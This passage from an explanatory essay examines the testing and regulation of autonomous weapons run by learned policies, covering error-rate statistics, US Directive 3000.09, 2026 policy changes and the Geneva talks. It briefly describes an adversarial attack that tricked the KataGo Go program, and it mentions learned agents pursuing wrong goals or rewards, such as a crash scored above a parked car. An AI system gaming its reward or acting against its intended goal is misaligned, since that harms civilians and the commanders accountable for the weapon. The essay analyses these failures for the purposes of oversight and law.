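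These runners were not very good, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, also succeeded in attacking KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The method was simple enough for people to learn, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online.

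KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. Go ought to be easy to defend, because its rules never change and both players see the whole board.

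To train an attacker like this, an enemy would need a copy of the weapon's policy and a simulator to run it in. Capturing a copy is realistic, since Ukrainian officials say they could read code from the wreck of the Zaporizhzhia drone. Building the simulator is harder, and the enemy can't replace it by playing millions of practice games against a real drone. But once the enemy finds a trick that works, it will probably work on every drone with the same policy.

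### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon attacks something it shouldn't in a fraction p of its missions, and each mission is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n test missions without such an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean missions to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

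Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If one of the missions fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p in total.

| Error rate to rule out | Missions needed with no failures | Missions needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

At ten flights a day, 30,000 missions would take more than eight years. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do.

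Even if all 21 X-62A flights were free of errors, they would rule out only error rates above about 13% per flight at 95% confidence, because 0.867²¹ is about 0.05. The evidence is weaker still because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to the Air Force's release. A tester can add up error-free flights only if they test the same system. If a drone retrains every week on new strikes, its testers have to restart the count each week unless the engineers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

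#### Using a simulator to get the numbers

A simulator can run 30,000 missions quickly, but the results only limit the error rate in the simulator. If one real mission in 100 contains something the simulator lacks, and the drone makes an error in half of those missions, its real error rate is at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times the rate the simulated tests appeared to rule out.

Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a drone makes errors only in fog near a town, which occurs on one mission in 1,000. A tester who runs 1,000 missions in those conditions and sees 100 errors can estimate the overall error rate as 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would take about 10,000 missions to produce one error. But the tester still needs to know how often fog near a town occurs in the field. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous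 Agent Evaluation*, found dangerous situations automatically by learning from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent. Their method found rare failures in simulated driving and walking in minutes or hours instead of days.

Neither method gives a reliable error rate against an enemy who can choose the situations. Testing KataGo in 30,000 games against the best human players would have suggested that it wins nearly every game, but one attacker beat it in 97% of their games. Testers can hire a team to look for tricks, as the Go researchers did, but a failed search shows only that this team didn't find one.

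Testing works best for a weapon with a narrow task. If it attacks only ships of a known type in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, its designers can list most of what it will encounter and build realistic trials. For a weapon used in a city, they would have to test how it responds to children, refugees and surrendering soldiers, and nobody can run thousands of realistic trials with those people in front of a live weapon.

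### What the American directive requires

The main American rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and it does not require a person to approve each attack.

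Its testing rule requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a count of clean trials isn't enough. In principle, this covers opponents like the blocker that lay on the ground. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. A system with no radio link can't request input, so it would have to stop.

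Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The armed services also have to monitor weapons for changes that call for further testing. These rules matter for learned policies because retraining can alter behaviour without any visible change to the machine. But someone must decide when a retrained network differs "substantially" from the approved one, and they can't do that just by comparing the millions of numbers in the two networks.

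The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Pentagon's original 2012 directive lists enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. The Federation also quotes the definition of an "unintended engagement", which includes unacceptable damage around a legitimate target as well as an attack on the wrong one. Damage to the house beside the radar would therefore count, even though the drone's reward did not include it.

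The directive has several gaps:

- It sets no error rate. A weapon needs "sufficient confidence", and a senior official is to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.
- It exempts some weapons from the senior review, including systems that operators supervise while they defend a base against incoming missiles. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were much like this.
- It does not apply to autonomous cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons. A language model that chooses the targets for an officer to approve might therefore fall outside it.

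*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* does not mention reward functions. Its closest provision is an ethical principle that calls for auditable methods, data sources and design procedures. An auditor could reasonably ask for the reward function under that principle, but no rule requires anyone to check it for the kind of fault that gave a crash a higher reward than a parked car.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, but acknowledged that it showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process.

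### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the purpose as keeping autonomous weapons within the chain of command, and adds that commanders remain personally accountable. Just Security still described the update as pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text still seems to apply.

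The update could close one of the gaps. CSIS discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would make mission-planning software part of a weapon. Just Security argues for clearer definitions but no overhaul.

Other American policies have moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI would start actions while people monitor it. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, and that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the doctrine is about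 future systems and the Pentagon was describing current ones.

Congress may set a firmer limit. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

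These answers don't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because some of the projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the memo is guidance. The answers about monitoring are still worrying. If a tester can't run 30,000 trials before a system is used, much of the evidence about rare errors has to come from monitoring it in use.

The Pentagon is also changing how it chooses what to buy. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that, under Project Agincourt, the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems the armed forces expand and which they cut. This should expose weapons that don't work in practice. It also rewards companies for scoring well, so its effect will depend on how the systems are scored. If the judges count hits but not mistaken attacks, companies will have a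 reason to train weapons that fire readily, much as Colombia's army gave its soldiers a reason to increase body counts.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva conference

In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and situations of use, with a human able to step in.

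How the first ban would affect learned weapons depends on what "sufficiently" means. If a fixed policy has passed 30,000 realistic trials, its users can predict that it will go wrong in fewer than one mission in 10,000, but they can't predict which mission, and they may be unable to explain the error. Artillery crews can't predict where a single shell will land either, but they know roughly how far shells scatter around the aiming point. A learned policy's errors may not stay near the target. The weapon could hit 9,999 radars exactly and then fly to a television station. A weapon that keeps learning in the field would be even less likely to satisfy the Red Cross.

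States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, they agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. This was progress, because as recently as March the Congressional Research Service (2026) had noted that international forums had no agreed definition.

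The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 of them had wanted negotiations on a binding ban. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that the states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and the convention works by consensus, so any single state can block a decision.

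A group of government experts will do the drafting and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN vote the month before. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down". The critics have a point about the pace, because Russia and Ukraine are already testing fully autonomous targeting, and both could be using it regularly before the two years end.

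#### Does the draft cover reward functions?

The states have not yet drafted the instrument. The closest thing to a negotiating text is the "rolling text" that the expert group's chair has revised between sessions. The May 2025 version covered human judgement and control, testing, legal reviews, unintended bias, and limits on targets, time and area. It contained nothing specific about training objectives or reward functions, though the group has kept working on the wording since.

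Governments have good reasons to regulate a weapon's behaviour instead of its rewards. The coin agents showed that a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal, so approving a reward function wouldn't make a weapon safe. A rule about rewards also wouldn't cover weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drone, which may have learned only from labelled pictures. Governments would also be reluctant to show a rival their weapons' reward functions.

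A reward function can reveal problems that tests miss. If reviewers see that it has no penalty for hitting a bystander, they know to test how the weapon behaves around bystanders. A rule could require designers to give their own country's reviewers the reward function and a list of what it leaves out. This would add little burden and would not require disclosing the function to other countries.

### Whether existing law is enough

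Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether each new weapon would break the law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. *"Out of the Loop"* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, but that the law already forbids a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target. On this view, a learned weapon too unpredictable to direct that way is already illegal.

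Supporters also argue that autonomy could reduce mistakes. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that better sensors and guidance could help forces avoid civilians. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a human mistake during a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

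Ramos accepts that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. He still wants a person to make the decision in ground combat, because he thinks recognising patterns in an image is not the same as judging what someone intends. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where fewer things could cause errors.

The Ramos case supports both sides. Trained men with good information misjudged the situation, and a machine with the same reports might well have fired too. But Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. If a learned policy had fired, responsibility could have fallen on the commander who launched it, the officials who approved it or the engineers who chose its reward, and other copies of the policy would have kept making the same mistake.

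Those who think learned weapons can't be lawful start from the difficulty of testing them. A legal reviewer can apply the rule against indiscriminate weapons only if somebody knows what the weapon will do, and nobody can run enough realistic trials to find out how a learned policy will behave in a crowded city. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument doesn't solve this problem. It implies that the reviewer should refuse approval when the evidence is missing, but the reviewer works for the government that wants the weapon and usually doesn't publish the result of the review.

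The two sides disagree less about a weapon that targets warships in waters where testing is feasible and few civilians are present. On weapons used in cities, supporters of existing law would have to show that a reviewer has at least once rejected a weapon for lack of evidence about rare errors. Their opponents would have to show that a treaty would change what the United States and Russia build even if neither joined.
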